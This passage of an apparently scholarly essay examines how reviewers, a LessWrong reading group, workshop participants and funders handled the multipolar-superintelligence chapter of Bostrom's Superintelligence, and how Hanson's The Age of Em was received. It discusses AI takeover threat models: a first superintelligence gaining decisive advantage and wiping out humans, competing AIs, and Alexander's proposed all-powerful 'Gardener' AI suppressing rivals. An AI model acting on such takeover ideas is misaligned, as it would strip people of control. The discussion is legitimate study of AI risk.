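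Thorn mentions chapter 11 in one sentence, while describing chapters 5 and 6. He writes that it covers the effects on humanity if several superintelligent beings exist and none becomes dominant. He doesn't say what those effects would be, so a reader of the review wouldn't learn that Bostrom expects wages to collapse or worries about an economy with nobody conscious in it. When he reaches that point in the book, he goes from chapter 10 to chapter 12.

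Thorn's own argument is about control, and it is a good technical point about the design of a single mind. Bostrom thinks that giving an AI sound standards of belief may be easier than giving it good goals, because two reasoners who start with somewhat different assumptions will eventually agree if they both update correctly on enough evidence. Thorn replies that someone still has to specify when a proposition counts as evident, and can therefore be updated on, and that nobody knows how to do this.

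Brundage had a better opportunity to discuss chapter 11. He devotes several paragraphs to people who doubt that one AI project could take over, including Hanson, who argues that innovation is too widely spread for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Brundage then says that the book would still be useful "even if one dominant superintelligence does not rapidly arise", because it has lessons for designing less powerful AI systems to be ethical and is a model of how to analyse future technological risks. He does not add that chapter 11 is about the case where no single superintelligence dominates. Later he writes that Bostrom broadens his scope beyond individual superintelligent systems in the final chapters, meaning chapters 14 and 15.

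Häggström had an even better opportunity to discuss the multipolar chapter. He begins his review with an earlier issue of *Axess*, which had run a theme section by eight writers on robots and jobs. He asks what will happen when machines take over more and more intellectual work, and whether society can get through the change without terrible consequences. He then moves to what he calls a longer and more radical perspective, in which more is at stake than a turbulent labour market, and introduces Bostrom's book as part of that. But Bostrom covers the labour market too, and "Of horses and men" in chapter 11 deals with the same question as the magazine's theme section.

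Lack of space was part of the reason. Häggström says he had far more to discuss than he could fit in, and he promises more blog posts. Five followed, on whether human values are incoherent, preserving the Milky Way, political reality, geniuses working on the control problem, and what makes a research accomplishment important. None of their titles refers to a world of competing AIs.

One of his readers did raise the subject in a Swedish comment under the review, asking whether superintelligent AIs would all agree with one another and whether it might make sense to build as many different ones as possible from the start. The reply, evidently from Häggström, is that they probably wouldn't agree and that building many sounds horribly dangerous. The second answer is close to Bostrom's view, but it includes no argument or reference to chapter 11.

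Gordon summarizes the book in four parts: machine intelligence is feasible, it will probably improve itself very quickly and become a singleton, the singleton's purposes may not be benign, and we should prepare. He says that by "rapidly" Bostrom means seconds, hours or days, not months or years. This is too strong, since Bostrom also took seriously a takeoff lasting months. Gordon gives Bostrom's conclusion without its condition, so his summary doesn't show that Bostrom considered a world with several superintelligences.

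### Is the omission surprising?

Thorn covered every chapter, so only the other five reviewers chose which ones to cover. If each of the five had picked a third of the chapters at random, there would be about a 13% chance that they all missed chapter 11. If reviewers' usual habits cut each one's chance of covering it to one in ten, that figure would rise to 59%. Five reviews are too few for the gap in the table to prove much.

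Three of the five reviewers clearly discuss chapter 7, and if reviewers chose chapters at random, three or more would pick it about 21% of the time. The other two, Davis and Gordon, never name the chapter's two theses, and the paperclip examples they use are also in chapter 8. Counting them would make the result look more remarkable, because all five would pick chapter 7 by chance only 0.4% of the time.

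Chapter 14, "The strategic picture", is a more useful comparison. It is 27 pages long, one more than chapter 11, and comes later in the book, so tired readers should have skipped it at least as often. (One of Häggström's commenters reported having read about half the book.) Yet Thorn summarizes chapter 14, Brundage spends several paragraphs on it, and Goertzel disputes its claims about a joint international project to build superintelligence. Neither length nor position explains why these three reviewers wrote more about it than about chapter 11.

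Part of chapter 14 is about rival AI projects and how to get them to cooperate. Brundage complains that Bostrom doesn't explain how to bring about measures such as cross-investment between AI companies in a competitive market. So the reviewers had no difficulty thinking about many actors when these were companies and governments racing to build the first superintelligence, but they left out the world after that, with several superintelligences in it. This fits the idea that they overlooked that world because they pictured the race as having one winner. But chapter 14 also has an advantage unrelated to framing, because it gives advice, and people who review a book about a danger want to know what the author thinks we should do.

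### Danaher's selection

The philosopher John Danaher wrote a series of blog posts on the book in the summer of 2014 and, unlike the six reviewers, explained how he chose which chapters to cover. In the series index, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (0)* (2014), he says he won't have the time or energy to cover everything and will focus on the parts that interest him most, which are the claim that superintelligent AI could spell doom for humans and some of the strategies for containing the risk. He adds that he has read significant portions of the book but not all of it.

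The series covered three chapters. It began with *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), on the orthogonality thesis, and stayed with chapter 7 for a second post. The third and fourth posts dealt with chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", which Danaher considers the most important in the book. The fifth and sixth dealt with chapter 9. In the last of these, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), he goes through four ways of giving an AI acceptable motives:

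- programming rules into it directly
- confining its ambitions to a narrow task
- giving it a procedure for working out its own ethical standards
- starting with a human mind and making it more intelligent

He then says that this "might be it" for the series, though he may write two more posts on chapter 10 if he has time. Months later, an online reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 14*, still described that post as his last on the book so far. He therefore stopped two chapters short of chapter 11, and his plan went no further than chapter 10.

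Danaher's reconstruction of the doom argument makes the omission more interesting. His third post, which *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014) continues, sets out three premises. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others, its goals could be almost anything, and it would have reason to acquire resources without limit. Humans are made of useful resources and depend on many more. The first superintelligence could therefore have the power and a reason to do things that wipe us out.

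Danaher examines the second and third starting points carefully. He also considers two replies to the argument, that programmers would test the machine for safety and that they would give it harmless goals. But the claim about the first superintelligence comes from an earlier chapter that his series doesn't cover, so he assumes it without examining it. If several AIs of similar power arrived together, this version of the argument could not rely on that first premise, and readers would have to turn to chapter 11 to learn what happens then.

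This is easy to overinterpret. Danaher was trying to understand an argument that he found disturbing, and it was reasonable to take one premise as given for a few blog posts. He gives no reason for thinking that multipolar worlds are unlikely or unimportant, so his choice isn't a reasoned rejection of them. He chose what interested him. A framing would work mainly by influencing what people find interesting, but a well-written chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" would influence that too.

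### Davis and the reply from MIRI

Davis's review drew a published reply, so the exchange shows what a critic and a defender of the book each thought was worth arguing about. Davis calls the first three chapters the best survey of their material he has seen, and his objections are to the rest. He says Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, and assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. The growth in brain size from the earliest animals to our recent ancestors brought no great increase in power, so Davis asks what would follow if a superintelligence were to us as an elephant is to a mouse. He also thinks it absurd that a machine could easily outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people.

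Davis's last objection is that Bostrom makes ethics look far harder than intelligence. Davis argues that a machine good enough at manipulating people to take over the world would need to understand what people consider moral, and he can't see why it would then be difficult to make the machine follow that morality. He suggests picking a set of admirable dead people and instructing the AI not to do anything most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He specifies dead people because the AI might change the minds of living ones. He would also build in an off switch that the machine cannot reach.

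The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the control problem, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom's equations are only illustrations and that his case doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. The important questions are whether an AI that is good at programming could improve its own programming ability, how quickly the improvements would build on one another, and whether its other abilities would keep up. Speed alone could be enough, since an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human scientist could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour.

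MIRI points out that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Programmers could ask the AI to work out what morality requires, but they would need to have solved much of the problem already before they could trust its answer. This seems right, and it is a serious difficulty for Davis's list of admirable people, since someone still has to get the machine to care about the list.

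Neither Davis's review nor MIRI's reply uses chapter 11, even though it bears on their dispute. Davis sets one AI against eight billion humans, and MIRI asks whether an AI could overpower humanity. MIRI imagines several AIs at one point, but they are "a small community of scientist AIs" who share the same advantage over humans and seem to be on the same side. An AI a million times faster than people would have no speed advantage over another AI that is just as fast. How much of MIRI's answer holds up depends partly on whether that second AI would exist, and on what the two would do to each other and to us. Davis could have raised this but didn't, and MIRI's reply kept to the points he had raised.

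### Did the reviewers just follow the book?

In defence of all these writers, the main argument of Bostrom's book is about one superintelligence, and they reported the book he wrote. Gordon says that the discussion of a singleton's purposes and how to influence them "occupies most of the book". Even the publicity description is about whether an intelligence explosion can be made survivable and how one could achieve a "controlled detonation". Häggström explains the control problem with the same image, though he may have taken it from the book rather than the blurb.

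The subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", probably also made reviewers less likely to discuss Chapter 11. Both Brundage and Davis organize their reviews around those three words, and the chapter doesn't clearly belong under any of them. It comes among the strategies, but most of it describes what a multipolar world would be like. A reviewer who follows the subtitle will cover how superintelligence might arrive, why it might kill us and what to do about that, and will have no obvious place for an economy of competing machines.

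Some reviewers may also have discouraged ordinary readers from getting as far as the multipolar chapter. Popular Science Books, a review website, said in July 2014 that the first few chapters were for everyone, but most of the book would probably best suit undergraduates in philosophy or AI.

All this explains why control gets more space than multipolar worlds, but it explains less well why chapter 11 gets so much less than its share of the pages. Thorn's chapter-by-chapter summary wasn't about the main thesis, yet it still gave chapter 11 only about a third of its proportional share. The reviews also include material with no close connection to the control problem. Several describe whole brain emulation, and Thorn and Brundage mention the genetic enhancement of humans. Those topics only partly count against the explanation, because they come from the opening chapters, which reviewers always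 favour.

The defence therefore answers the charge that reviewers misread the book, but it shifts the question from the reviewers to Bostrom, because if a framing steered them away from chapter 11, most of that framing was his. Nobody in the sample considered the multipolar chapter and gave a reason for setting it aside, as a reasoned rejection would require. Nobody argued with its content either, though we would expect some reviewers to do so if the chapter had been outnumbered rather than ignored.

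### Critics who didn't want a singleton

Reviewers who share Bostrom's picture of one dominant AI may see chapter 11 as a digression and skip it. That reason for skipping it doesn't apply to critics who reject the picture, and they ought to find the chapter useful.

Goertzel is the best test because he rejects Bostrom's picture and has the most space. He dislikes Bostrom's idea of a small, tightly controlled project and prefers to develop AI in the open, partly because this makes it more likely that several AIs will emerge in different places, "creating a balanced field of multiple AGIs" (artificial general intelligences) that have to coordinate with one another. He guesses that such a field would prevent disasters better than a single project would, but says the question is open to debate.

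Bostrom had already taken up that debate in chapter 11, but Goertzel neither cites the chapter nor answers it. He suggests that his multiple AGIs might fuse into some sort of combined mind, which sounds much like one of the ways Bostrom thinks a multipolar world could turn back into a singleton.

Goertzel comes closest to the chapter when he discusses competition. He argues that the winners of a struggle among powerful AIs might be those that don't care about preserving themselves, because they are free to build successors quite unlike themselves. He says that Bostrom acknowledges this sort of possibility vaguely and "almost in passing". However, chapter 11 discusses at length what competition would select for among digital minds. That discussion isn't exactly Goertzel's point, but it's close enough that someone with the chapter in mind would surely have mentioned it.

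One of Goertzel's footnotes cites pages 179–183, which are in chapter 11 of the hardback, but he was almost certainly using a different edition. The passage he quotes is about an AI improving itself. He also places Bostrom's example of a machine that paralyses people's faces into smiles on pages 145–147, whereas Danaher finds it on page 120. A similar shift would put the footnoted passage in chapter 10 of the hardback.

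Goertzel says that a full response would be longer than the book, so he will keep to the points that bear directly on existential risk, the danger of human extinction, because they have attracted the most attention in the media and among intellectuals. This is a sensible way to limit an article, but it means that a hostile reader chose which parts of the book to answer by how much attention they had already received. Later in the same article he warns that people who disagree with Bostrom can be drawn into arguing on his terms and lose sight of other perspectives. For another perspective, he turns to other thinkers, who see intelligence as an open-ended process in a large population of interacting agents, rather than to the part of Bostrom's book that already considers many agents.

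Fodor's five-part critique, which begins with *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, seems to divide up the subject in much the same way. Fodor argues against a fast takeoff in one part and discusses what AIs would want, whether alignment is tractable, and expected value in others. A slower takeoff makes a multipolar world more likely, so the argument against a fast one leads naturally to chapter 11, but none of the five parts is about multipolar outcomes.

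If believers had missed the multipolar material only because they expected a lone maximizer, these critics should have noticed it. They didn't, which suggests that supporters and opponents alike took the book to be about one machine and argued about that. If so, the critics share the blame with Bostrom's followers. The general press may have encouraged this reading. According to a 2017 review in *Information Research*, *Bostrom, Nick. Superintelligence* (2017), the book first attracted interest because popular journalism attributed to it a horrendous scenario of a future dominated by intelligent robots.

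A more ordinary explanation for the critics' silence is that chapter 11 would have been awkward for them, because it offers little support for the argument that many AIs are safer than one. A critic might reasonably prefer not to bring it up, but would then leave Bostrom's best reply unanswered.

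## What did AI safety readers and funders do with the multipolar material in 2014–2017?

Reviewers of *Superintelligence* could skip chapter 11, the multipolar chapter, but a reading group on LessWrong went through the whole book in order. Members who thought the chapter irrelevant could only choose not to comment on it, and if many had, the number of comments would have dropped.

### Twenty-nine weeks on LessWrong

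Katja Grace ran the group for MIRI, the nonprofit that had replied to Davis. She announced it in *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), and it met from 15 September 2014 to the end of March 2015. MIRI's reading guide set about half a chapter a week. Every Monday evening Grace posted a summary with notes and ideas for further research, then added her own questions in the comments. Anyone could join, including people without time to read the book.

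The guide covered chapter 11 over three weeks in January 2015, one for each of the chapter's main parts: wages and population, the lives of the machines, and the later formation of a singleton. That was 10% of the guide's 29 weeks, the same as the chapter's share of the pages. The totals in this table come from the comment counts on LessWrong's *Reading Group* page.

| Chapter | Weeks | Comments | Average per week |
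|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (control) | 13–14 | 76 | 38 |
| 10 (control) | 15–16 | 68 | 34 |
| 11 (multipolar) | 17–19 | 125 | 42 |
| 12 (control) | 20–22 | 65 | 22 |
| 13 (control) | 23–25 | 157 | 52 |
| 14 (strategy) | 26–28 | 63 | 21 |

The multipolar weeks drew 38, 52 and 35 comments, an average of about 42. The ten weeks on the control chapters averaged about 37, or 30 without week 23, which drew 98. That week covered coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

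The reading group's comments rose slightly at chapter 11 and fell by about half at chapter 12. If readers had sidelined chapter 11, comments should have dipped there and recovered at chapter 12. The group differed from the reviews even more sharply on chapter 14. Three reviews gave that chapter more space than chapter 11, but the group left twice as many comments on chapter 11 as on chapter 14.

From week 6 onwards, chapter 11 received 12% of the comments in 12.5% of the weeks. Over the whole book, it received only 7% of the comments (125 of 1,753) in 10% of the weeks, because participation was highest at the start and the first five weeks account for 42% of all comments. The control chapters also fell short of their share over the whole book for the same reason. Chapter 11 received 4.8 comments per page, and the control chapters received 4.9.

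These are rough measures. The counts include Grace's own questions, about half a dozen in each of the first two multipolar weeks. She said she would post some every week, so they probably inflate all the averages by similar amounts. The counts also include comments added long after the week ended. One long argument between two people can double a week's total, and the control weeks ranged from 11 comments to 98, so a difference between 42 and 37 is too small to be meaningful. The votes on the posts are no more decisive, averaging 10 for chapter 11 and 12 for the control chapters.

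Even so, a group with no interest in the subject would be unlikely to have commented this much. The three weeks on chapter 11 drew 125 comments in total, and the seven control weeks nearest to it averaged 30 each. If the group had given the chapter about a third of its proportional share, as Thorn did, those three weeks would have drawn about 30 comments in total.

A bigger problem is that these readers were a small group who had chosen to join, and those still there in January had already spent 16 weeks on a difficult book. They were probably more patient with chapter 11 than most people who cite *Superintelligence*, and many may never have done any AI safety research.

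In the notes to *Superintelligence 17*, Grace says that the small space given to multipolar outcomes probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus that a singleton is "more likely or more important". Her view is useful evidence because she knew the people working on these questions and was writing for an organization that worked on controlling AI. If she was right, the emphasis was largely Bostrom's choice, and other people in the field knew that. But the only dissenter she names is Hanson, whom she calls perhaps the loudest and with whom she was about to hold an event. There could still have been a fairly broad consensus against him.

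### What the readers argued about

The number of comments shows only that people were talking. Roughly half the comments in week 17 were about wages, resources and population. Readers asked whether people would respond to falling wages by having fewer children, or more, as many did in the past. One suggested that humanity could stay ahead of the Malthusian limit by spreading through space. Another replied that reachable space grows at most as the cube of time, while a population can keep doubling, so the population always catches up.

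In another comment, a reader pointed out that many people believe everyone should have a vote, almost everyone has a right to reproduce, and nobody should be able to buy an election, and that these beliefs would be hard to combine once minds can pay for copies of themselves. Someone replied that people might avoid the conflict by refusing to count digital minds as persons.

About a fifth of the comments are on art and courtship. Bostrom had argued that audits could replace much display, including art. A reader asked why men don't already woo women with an app from an accounting firm that certifies their wealth and fitness. Grace's readers discussed this with some enthusiasm, but one found the whole discussion disgusting, and a professional artist called Bostrom's view of art "quite chilling".

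Only a few comments in week 17 deal with catastrophe. One reader thought that a multipolar world was unlikely to arise by itself, because the first military to get a superintelligence would stop anyone else from getting one. The same reader suggested that a sensible group might deliberately make several, since AIs that had to live with one another might learn to tolerate people too. Someone else objected that if progress comes in small steps, one military might never have such a lead. Another reader read Bostrom as saying that multipolar worlds could turn out very good or very bad, and worried that nobody would be able to stop a bad one.

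Grace asked whether people should do anything in advance about very low wages or very large populations. Nobody seems to have replied.

The next week's thread, *Superintelligence 18*, is livelier, and Hanson evidently took part, because one reply opens with "Hi Robin". He objected to Bostrom's comparison between poor workers and slaves, saying that most people who ever lived were poor but did not live like slaves. He also thought it fanciful that employers would select for workers who would donate all their pay, since workers near subsistence have hardly anything to donate. He thought the important question was whether people would agree to make copies of themselves knowing that the copies would earn very little. Others doubted that ems would keep the luxurious surroundings Hanson promised them, because ems who were at all distracted from work by their surroundings would lose out to ems who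 didn't care about them.

About a quarter of that week's comments were in one exchange about how a society of copies could avoid mass poverty. A reader proposed treating all the copies of one person as a single "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes, a basic income and the right to run its own affairs. A unit that copied itself recklessly would bear the consequences alone. Other readers asked whether a unit could kill its own members, and when a copy that had changed enough would have the right to leave. Another problem was that hard-working units might take resources from easygoing ones by force, hacking or politics. The proposer assumed that an authority with a monopoly on power would prevent this, and somebody replied that in that case "you're back to a singleton scenario".

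Another reader had already argued that any rule limiting reproduction would probably need a singleton to enforce it. Bostrom says much the same about treaties in the pages the group read a week later. Readers who tried to make a multipolar world tolerable thus kept concluding, from their own arguments about population and enforcement, that it would probably need a single authority.

This suggests a test for absorption. If the group had cared about chapter 11 mainly for its account of how a singleton forms, week 19 should have been the busiest of the chapter's three weeks, but it was the quietest. It drew 35 comments, 28% of the chapter's total, and the section it covered is about a third of the chapter's pages.

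The first two weeks of discussion give the neglect charge some support. People treated the multipolar world mostly as a puzzle in economics and evolution. They argued well about whether it would be poor, unequal or joyless, but said much less about how it might kill people or what anyone could do about that. Bostrom had approached the chapter in much the same way. Grace did suggest, in her notes for week 18, investigating which measures would help bring about good multipolar outcomes. She also disagreed with Bostrom's suggestion that most humans might end up eking out a living on their savings. She thought they would do quite well if they owned some capital, didn't have most of it stolen and didn't multiply too fast.

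### "Meditations on Moloch"

In the week 18 thread, one reader linked to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay Scott Alexander had published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in July 2014. Alexander had been reading *Superintelligence* that month. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he says he may review the book later but wants to write about something that "jumped out" at him on page 173, the "Disneyland without children" passage in chapter 11.

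Alexander sides with Bostrom against Hanson and says he has argued with Hanson about this. If minds compete at the edge of subsistence and can edit themselves, he expects them to remove everything that doesn't help them compete, including love, family, art and hobbies. He mentions in passing that he finds singleton scenarios more likely. The rest of the post, which he labels "total crackpottery", speculates that new conscious creatures might evolve out of the patterns in such an economy.

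*Meditations on Moloch* is much more ambitious. Alexander takes the name of the monstrous god in Allen Ginsberg's poem and uses it for what he calls multipolar traps. In such a trap, one competitor finds a way to get ahead by giving up something else of value, and the others have to do the same or lose. Everyone ends up in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the thing they gave up. One of his fourteen examples is an island of rats that make art. When food runs short, the rats that give up art to look for food have more surviving offspring, until none make art.

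Alexander lists four things that have kept such traps from ruining everything so far. There are sometimes more resources than anyone can use, bodies have physical limits, businesses and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate through laws and customs. He then argues that technology will weaken all four, drawing partly on Bostrom's chapter. Software can copy itself as fast as it finds hardware, so it would escape the physical limits on human reproduction and soon use up any surplus resources. Machines that do every job better than people would leave businesses with no reason to please human workers or, before long, human customers. Consciousness is the last thing lost in Alexander's account, and he again quotes the "Disneyland" passage to describe that loss.

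Alexander sees two ways this can end. One is a superintelligence that maximizes some arbitrary goal, such as paperclips, and destroys everything else. The other is Hanson's world of competing emulations, which Alexander calls a nightmare, though he admits Hanson doesn't see it as one. To escape both, he wants to put "a Gardener over the entire universe", a superintelligence that shares human values and is so far ahead that it can permanently suppress its competitors. If several such entities arose at once, he thinks "we would be super-doomed".

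The essay ends by favouring a single controller, and it fits the definition of absorption. But most of it is about the danger from many competing agents, and it presents a single AI as the cure. A reader whom Alexander convinced might reasonably work on the control problem, since somebody has to make sure the values of that AI are right. That reader's papers would be about one AI, and anyone counting papers would miss the multipolar argument that led to them.

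Alexander goes well beyond Bostrom, who claims in chapter 11 only that nothing guarantees the survival of what people value. Alexander thinks competition will destroy it unless something stops the competition altogether. A reader in the week 18 thread disputed this, arguing that ethics already works as a "distributed Gardener" because values such as fairness and justice push people to coordinate without anyone in overall charge. The same reader thought neither coordination nor competition was guaranteed to win.

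Readers of the essay also disputed its claim that a monarch is free from all competition. Real dictators depend on generals and officials and have to keep them loyal. A superintelligence might not need generals, but Alexander avoids this problem by assuming that it would hold more than half of all the power. If several AIs of similar strength arrived together, none would hold that much. His only advice for that case is to avoid it, so a reader who accepted the essay would have little reason to study how a multipolar world might go well.

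In *Moloch*, a reply on LessWrong, a member of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute urged everyone to read the essay and wrote that the institute might try to do some research on the idea.

### A workshop in Berkeley

Grace had more definite plans for research. She also ran AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. In *Event*, Grace (2015) invited people to a private house in Berkeley on the afternoon of 26 January 2015 to look for promising projects on multipolar scenarios. Hanson helped run the gathering. That evening the reading group moved on to chapter 12.

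The participants produced 31 suggestions, which Grace published as AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*. Some are labeled "concrete", meaning they are more likely to come with specific questions and workable methods.

| Heading | Projects | Labelled concrete | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths to multipolar scenarios | 9 | 7 | Collect records of how unevenly AI has progressed |
| What would happen in a multipolar scenario? | 13 | 1 | Predict the features of one such world in detail |
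| Safety in a multipolar scenario | 9 | 3 | Ask whether methods for controlling one AI still help when there are many |

Two narrower questions under the second heading also have the label, both about whether human owners could keep their capital. One is whether people could keep their investments while faster minds experienced millions of subjective years. The suggested method is to look at how often owners have lost their property in the past.

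The list covers risk much more thoroughly than the reading group's threads did. One project is to identify dangers peculiar to multipolar worlds or much worse in them, such as evolution leading somewhere nobody wanted, AIs poorly integrated into human society destroying it or letting others do so, and AIs with different values ending up with most of the resources. Other projects would study how multipolar AI would affect war between states, whether programs could enforce property rights and do nothing else, and whether competition would favour AIs that pursue goals of their own. According to one entry, it is a "common" view that a multipolar world would be better in the long run than a single dominant AI with bad values. Alexander feared both, but he did not suggest in his essay that the multipolar version might be the lesser evil.

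By early 2015, people in the field had written down many of the questions that critics would later call underexplored. The labels give some idea of why few people took them up. Even sympathetic participants had far more definite ideas about how to estimate the chance of a multipolar world than about how to study life in one or make it safe. This supports the view that the subject was hard to work on, though a single afternoon is a poor test of that. Grace also notes that the list includes whatever people suggested, in no order of priority.

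On 11 February, Grace (2015) offered the list in *Multipolar research questions* as inspiration for applicants to a new grants program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. According to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page, the institute awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round, an average of about $176,000.

At least two of the funded projects overlap with the list. One grant went to AI Impacts itself, partly to look for sudden jumps in other technologies as a way to find out whether AI progress is likely to come in jumps. This is close to the workshop's questions about uneven progress, and it bears on whether one project could get far ahead. The other project is mostly about aligning powerful AI systems, but it also aims to overcome obstacles to "flexible cooperation in multi-agent settings".

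Neither is a study of a multipolar world. The list probably didn't inspire either one, since the applicants describe both as already under way. Although AI Impacts had organized the workshop a few months earlier, its summary has nothing about what would happen in a multipolar scenario. Grace may have judged questions about jumps to be more useful, easier to answer, or more appealing to the institute's reviewers. One would also need to see the failed applications to tell whether the institute turned down proposals about competing AIs.

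### Open Philanthropy's grant to Hanson

One of the workshop's ideas did get its own funding. The list includes predicting a single scenario in detail, such as a world in which AI is much like today's software. In June 2016, seventeen months after the workshop, Open Philanthropy gave Hanson a grant to study almost exactly that scenario. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna support Open Philanthropy through their foundation, Good Ventures.

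Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) describes a grant of $264,525 over three years. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy added $12,910 because the university had raised its charge for releasing Hanson from teaching, bringing the total to $277,435. In the original budget, which accompanied Hanson's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, about 87% of the money was for salaries and benefits.

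Hanson proposed to assume that human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools, with no one actor dominating. The costs and values of these tools would vary much as they do in software now. He would then work out the social consequences during and after the transition. Unlike *The Age of Em*, this scenario had no brain emulations. In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson explains that he wanted to express what programmers know about their work in economic terms. He would describe the different inputs, products and styles of production in software, then put them into standard economic models to see what happens as software slowly takes over the economy. Ideally, the research would end in a book.

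Open Philanthropy wanted to see "a larger amount of thoughtful analysis" of how AI scenarios might play out. It didn't think Hanson's scenarios were necessarily the most likely, but it expected his data and analysis to be useful for thinking about AI generally, and hoped other researchers would apply his approach to other scenarios. It called *The Age of Em* thoughtful, though it didn't agree with everything in it, and described Hanson as an original thinker who knew economics and AI. He also had an outline ready before Open Philanthropy expressed interest.

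Its main reservation was that it might later judge the scenario to have been foreseeably very unlikely, for instance because advanced AI proved very different from other software. Hanson asked his blog's readers to say how future software would differ, in terms a software engineer or economist would understand. Some pointed to neural networks, which are hard to test and which engineers train on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules. Leading AI systems are now built on such networks, so the doubt was a good one. But it was a doubt about software, and would apply equally to a forecast in which one company wins.

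Open Philanthropy funded this proposal even though it doubted that the scenario was the most likely one. A funder that had sidelined multipolar worlds would have passed over the proposal or never asked about it. The grant was also more than one and a half times the average award in the Future of Life Institute's program.

This substantial piece of multipolar research depended on one economist and one willing funder. Open Philanthropy believed that no other funder planned to support the project, and that Hanson would work on something else without the grant. Hanson says he had never before received support for his work on the future, including during the years he spent on *The Age of Em*. He doesn't say whether he had ever asked for any, so it's unclear whether funders had rejected the subject or never had to consider it.

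The results are also hard to judge. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to find out later whether Hanson had found a research assistant and how that had gone, how far he had got with the book, and whether the progress seemed useful. Its grant page records the extra money in 2017 but has no answers to these questions and no sign that the book was finished.

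## How was The Age of Em received, and was it read as a book about AI risk?

*The Age of Em* got long, argumentative reviews, and several reviewers thought its world would be dangerous for humans. Hardly any reviewers drew a lesson from the book for AI safety work.

Four of the main reviewers had an interest in AI safety or catastrophic risk. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) was about 9,000 words long and drew 520 comments. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who had worked on the feasibility of brain emulation, posted *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Peter McCluskey, a private investor, asked how far above subsistence ems would earn. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017) for the journal *Futures*, and Hanson calls it the first academic review.

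Three others wrote about the book from outside those circles. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, praised it as "hard social science fiction" in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, then attacked it in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Ronald Bailey summarized it for the magazine *Reason* in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. Steven Poole wrote in *The Guardian* that he hated the em world, and Hanson answered him in *Guardian on Age of Em*.

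These were the people willing to write about the book. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says that most readers found it too weird and kept quiet. He had heard privately of many who planned to cover it but dropped the idea when they realized what it was about. The AI safety field's picture of a lone superintelligence can't have put these people off, since Hanson says they thought superintelligence was crazy too.

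### Which machine comes first

Alexander thought human-level AI would come before ems, and his best argument is that Hanson held the two technologies to different standards. Surveys of AI researchers generally put human-level AI less than 50 years away. Hanson instead relied on experts who had told him informally that their own fields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At 5% every twenty years, the whole distance would take 400 years. Alexander complains that for brain scanning, Hanson relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and didn't ask a single neuroscientist.

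Hanson had also argued that more research money would not speed up AI proportionately. Alexander looked up the study Hanson cited and found it was about crop productivity and government spending on agricultural research. He added that engineers usually succeed without copying biology. They built cars without artificial muscles and planes without flapping wings, whereas people trying to emulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons, were still struggling.

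Even Sandberg, who thinks there are fairly strong arguments for emulation, said Hanson had done too little to defend its plausibility. The physicist Richard Jones objected that brains evolved and were not engineered, so there is no reason to expect them to have a clean digital layer that a computer could copy.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that he claims expertise only on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, and that the likelihood of this is a side topic. In the book, he writes that his analysis should usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its assumptions hold, and at least 10% regardless.

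This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it gives readers who expect AI to arrive before emulations a good reason to put the book aside, whether they expect one powerful AI or many. A researcher could reject the emulation premise and still expect many competing AIs, so some of the apparent indifference to Hanson's multipolar scenario may have been indifference to emulation.

### Too human, or not human enough

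Reviewers also disputed whether ems would behave as Hanson describes, but disagreed about how he was wrong. Bailey doubted that copies would accept being switched off at the end of a task, since each would be a fully aware person. Poole said he would treat an offer to scan his brain and destroy his body as a threat of murder, and that ems with human minds might feel the same. Hanson replied to Poole that the em economy needs only a few willing people out of billions, and that if there were very few, each would earn trillions.

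Alexander and Caplan thought competition would leave ems much less human than Hanson expected. Alexander imagines employers giving every em the equivalent of a stimulant that acts only on chosen parts of the brain, with no body to suffer side effects. Employers might also control the em's reward centre directly, so that it never wants to think about anything but its task. He also points out that an em world would remove the main obstacles to understanding brains well enough to redesign them. Researchers could run trials on thousands of identical copies and restore any they damaged.

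Caplan reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. He asked why employers who copy only a tiny selection of humanity wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, most of Hanson's details about em love and religion would be wrong.

Hanson replied to both that human habits exist because they were useful. He argued that workers who take breaks produce more, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who neglect office politics lose out to those who don't. He saw Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also wrote long and careful essays, as the sort of person an em economy would copy nearly unchanged. He didn't address the point about experiments on copies.

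Hanson's answer to Poole also makes Caplan's objection harder to dismiss. If employers can search billions of people for a few who don't mind destructive scanning, they can presumably search for other convenient traits too. Hanson's best defence is that docility doesn't make people productive, and he challenged Caplan to name any highly productive worker who fitted the description.

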